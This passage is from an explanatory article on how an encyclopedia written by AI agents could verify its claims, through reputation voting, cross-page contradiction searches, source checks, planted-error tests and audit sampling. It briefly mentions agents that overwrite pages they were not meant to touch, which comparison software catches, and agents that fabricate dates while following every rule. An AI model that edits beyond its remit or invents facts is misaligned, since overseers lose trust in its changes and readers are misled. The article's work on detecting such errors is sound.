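Johnson then applied the protocol to real votes from Community Notes, in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. Across 1,670 notes, a majority vote matched Community Notes' decisions 99.1% of the time and the protocol matched them 98.9% of the time. This suggests that the protocol handles ordinary votes well, but the voters were people, not AI agents, and Community Notes had based its decisions on people's ratings.

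Reputation could make shared errors harder to correct. In its basic form, an agent's score is:

reputation = successes / (successes + failures)

Every agent starts with one success and one failure, so its score is 0.5. A vote that matches the final decision adds a success, and a vote against it adds a failure. Suppose five new agents vote on the bridge's date. Four have learned the wrong date, 1931, and one has read the report from 1933. After the vote, each of the four has a score of 2/3 and the dissenter has 1/3. If reputation alone set the weights, each of the four would count twice as much as the dissenter in the next vote.

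The protocol has some protection against this. An agent whose dispute leads to a retraction gains reputation, and in the simulation the agents that had approved the passage lost some. But these changes happen only after a dispute succeeds, and the new reviewers may share the misconception. It would be safer to base reputation on claims that someone has checked against outside sources.

Johnson's companion review, *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), screened 160 papers on online communities, trust systems and groups of agents. It argues that rules of conduct can't deal with honest fabrication. An agent that invents a date without intending to deceive can still submit it in the right format, answer questions politely and vote on time. The agent has broken no rule, so a system that judges only behaviour has no reason to reject the date. The review concludes that without external checks,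 false claims will accumulate however well the agents behave.

### Checking the bridge from start to finish

Suppose an entry says a bridge opened in 1931. To check it, the software could first ask agents on three different models when the bridge opened to traffic, and save their answers before showing any agent the entry. If all three say 1931 but none can name a source, they may all be repeating a common mistake.

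Another agent then searches the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that conflict with the date. The article on a ferry company says that its boats ran "until the new bridge opened in 1933". The agent checks that both articles refer to the same bridge and that 1933 wasn't a reopening. The ferry article names the bridge and calls it new, so at least one date is wrong. The software marks both dates as disputed without changing them.

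The agent next searches for an original record, looking for the bridge by name in newspaper archives, city records and engineering journals. It also finds six websites that give the date as 1931. Five of them cite the same guidebook, and the sixth appeared after the encyclopedia's entry and repeats one of its sentences. The guidebook's date came from the construction contract, which required the builders to finish in 1931. A newspaper from May 1933 describes the opening ceremony, and city council minutes from the week before show that the council approved the ceremony's cost.

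An editor reads these records and changes the date to 1933. The three matching answers don't count against the newspaper, because the guidebook's mistake can explain them. The editor cites both records and explains why 1931 is wrong. Otherwise, an agent that later found the six websites might think 1933 was a mistake and change the entry back to 1931.

Other pages may depend on the wrong date. Some, such as a list of bridges by year, are easy to find, but others never mention 1931. The engineer's biography says that the bridge was 40 years old when it closed in 1971, which should now be 38. The article on trams calls it the first bridge in the country to carry them, but a rival opened in 1932, before the corrected date. To find such statements, the encyclopedia has to record which claims it worked out from which others. After the correction, software can compare the pages the agent was meant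 to change with the ones it did change. *Retrieval as Reasoning* uses a similar comparison to catch agents that overwrite pages they weren't supposed to touch.

Suppose instead that the newspaper and the minutes are lost. A photograph from 1930 shows the bridge half built, and a bus timetable from 1934 has buses crossing it. The entry can then date the opening to between 1930 and 1934, and mention that the contract required completion in 1931. The article on trams can no longer state which bridge was first. The list of bridges needs a range of years, and the biography must give the bridge's age as roughly 40. An agent that picked the most common year would make all these pages look more certain than the evidence allows.

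Researchers have tried parts of this procedure, but in very different conditions:

| Part of the check | What has been tried |
|---|---|
| Separate first answers | Many experiments with AI agents, mostly on test questions |
| Search for conflicting pages | CLAIRE on Wikipedia, with people making the final decision |
| Comparison with outside sources | Audits of Grokipedia and LLMpedia, mostly by an AI judge |
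| Hidden votes and reputation | Simulated agents, and votes that people had already cast |
| Dissent shown beside the agreed text | Only proposed, in the forum discussions |
| Correction of every dependent claim | Only sketched here, though software for AI-compiled wikis can detect unplanned changes |

### Testing the whole system

One way to test such a system is to plant errors in a private copy of the encyclopedia and count how many it finds. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), the researchers pointed some of a scientific paper's citations at the wrong sources and widened some of its claims beyond the evidence. AI auditors found every planted error in each of three runs. They raised no false alarms about the unaltered citations and two about the unaltered claims, both arguable. But each auditor looked for only one kind of error, which may be why they did much better than the general reviewers in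 Litvak's test.

The planted errors should therefore include some that are hard to find. An editor could put the same wrong date on every page that mentions the bridge, so that no contradiction remains, or delete the paragraph about its collapse. Some should be mistakes the agents tend to make, taken from earlier questions they all got wrong. If the agents find only the errors a person thought up, the test will make the system look better than it is.

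In the second part of the test, people check a random sample of real claims against sources without seeing the agents' verdicts. The sample has to include claims that all the agents agree on. Suppose an encyclopedia has 100,000 claims, and the agents agree on 90,000 of them. Auditors check 400 of these and find that 12 (3%) are false. They also check 200 of the disputed claims and find that 60 (30%) are false. That suggests about 2,700 errors among the agreed claims and 3,000 among the disputed ones. Agreement is a useful sign here, since the error rate is ten times lower, but an editor who checked only the disputed claims would miss almost half of the errors. Because the first sample contained only 12 errors, the true number among the agreed claims could be anywhere from about 1,400 to 4,700.

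The auditors also have to decide how to sample claims. A sample of all claims measures the accuracy of the whole encyclopedia, including millions of pages that hardly anyone opens. Sampling popular pages more heavily gives a better estimate of how often readers come across an error.

For each citation, checkers should ask whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), nearly all the sources that AI agents cited for biomedical questions were real. But when two AI judges read the titles and abstracts of 4,649 of them, one found that 15.9% did not support the claim, and the other found that 10.6% did not. The full papers may have supported some of these claims.

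A report on the test should give both missed errors and false alarms. Suppose the agents find 70% of the planted errors and wrongly flag 5% of true claims. If they did equally well on the 100,000 real claims, of which about 5,700 are false, they would find 3,990 errors and miss 1,710. They would also flag about 4,715 true claims, so more than half of their warnings would be wrong. An agent that automatically changed every flagged claim could introduce more errors than it fixed.

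Counting an AI checker's false alarms takes care. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 warnings from one checker, which concerned only 160 different claims. The auditors separated real errors from the checker's mistakes, and from claims that conflicted with the evidence only because they came from another source or another version of the guidelines. Claims in an encyclopedia can also conflict with the evidence only because a source is out of date.

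Checking claims one at a time also can't show whether an article is balanced or complete. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia biography read as though it had a more conservative author. The same was true for only about half of the Democrats. An article can lean like this even if every sentence is accurate. To find omissions, auditors can pick important facts from a good source and check whether the article includes them.

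The auditors will make mistakes too. PolitiFact's November 2025 article on Grokipedia said Grokipedia was wrong about when the Nobel ceremony presents the physics prize. Grokipedia was right, and PolitiFact published a correction three weeks later. If auditors publish each claim with the evidence and their verdict, other people can find errors like that one.
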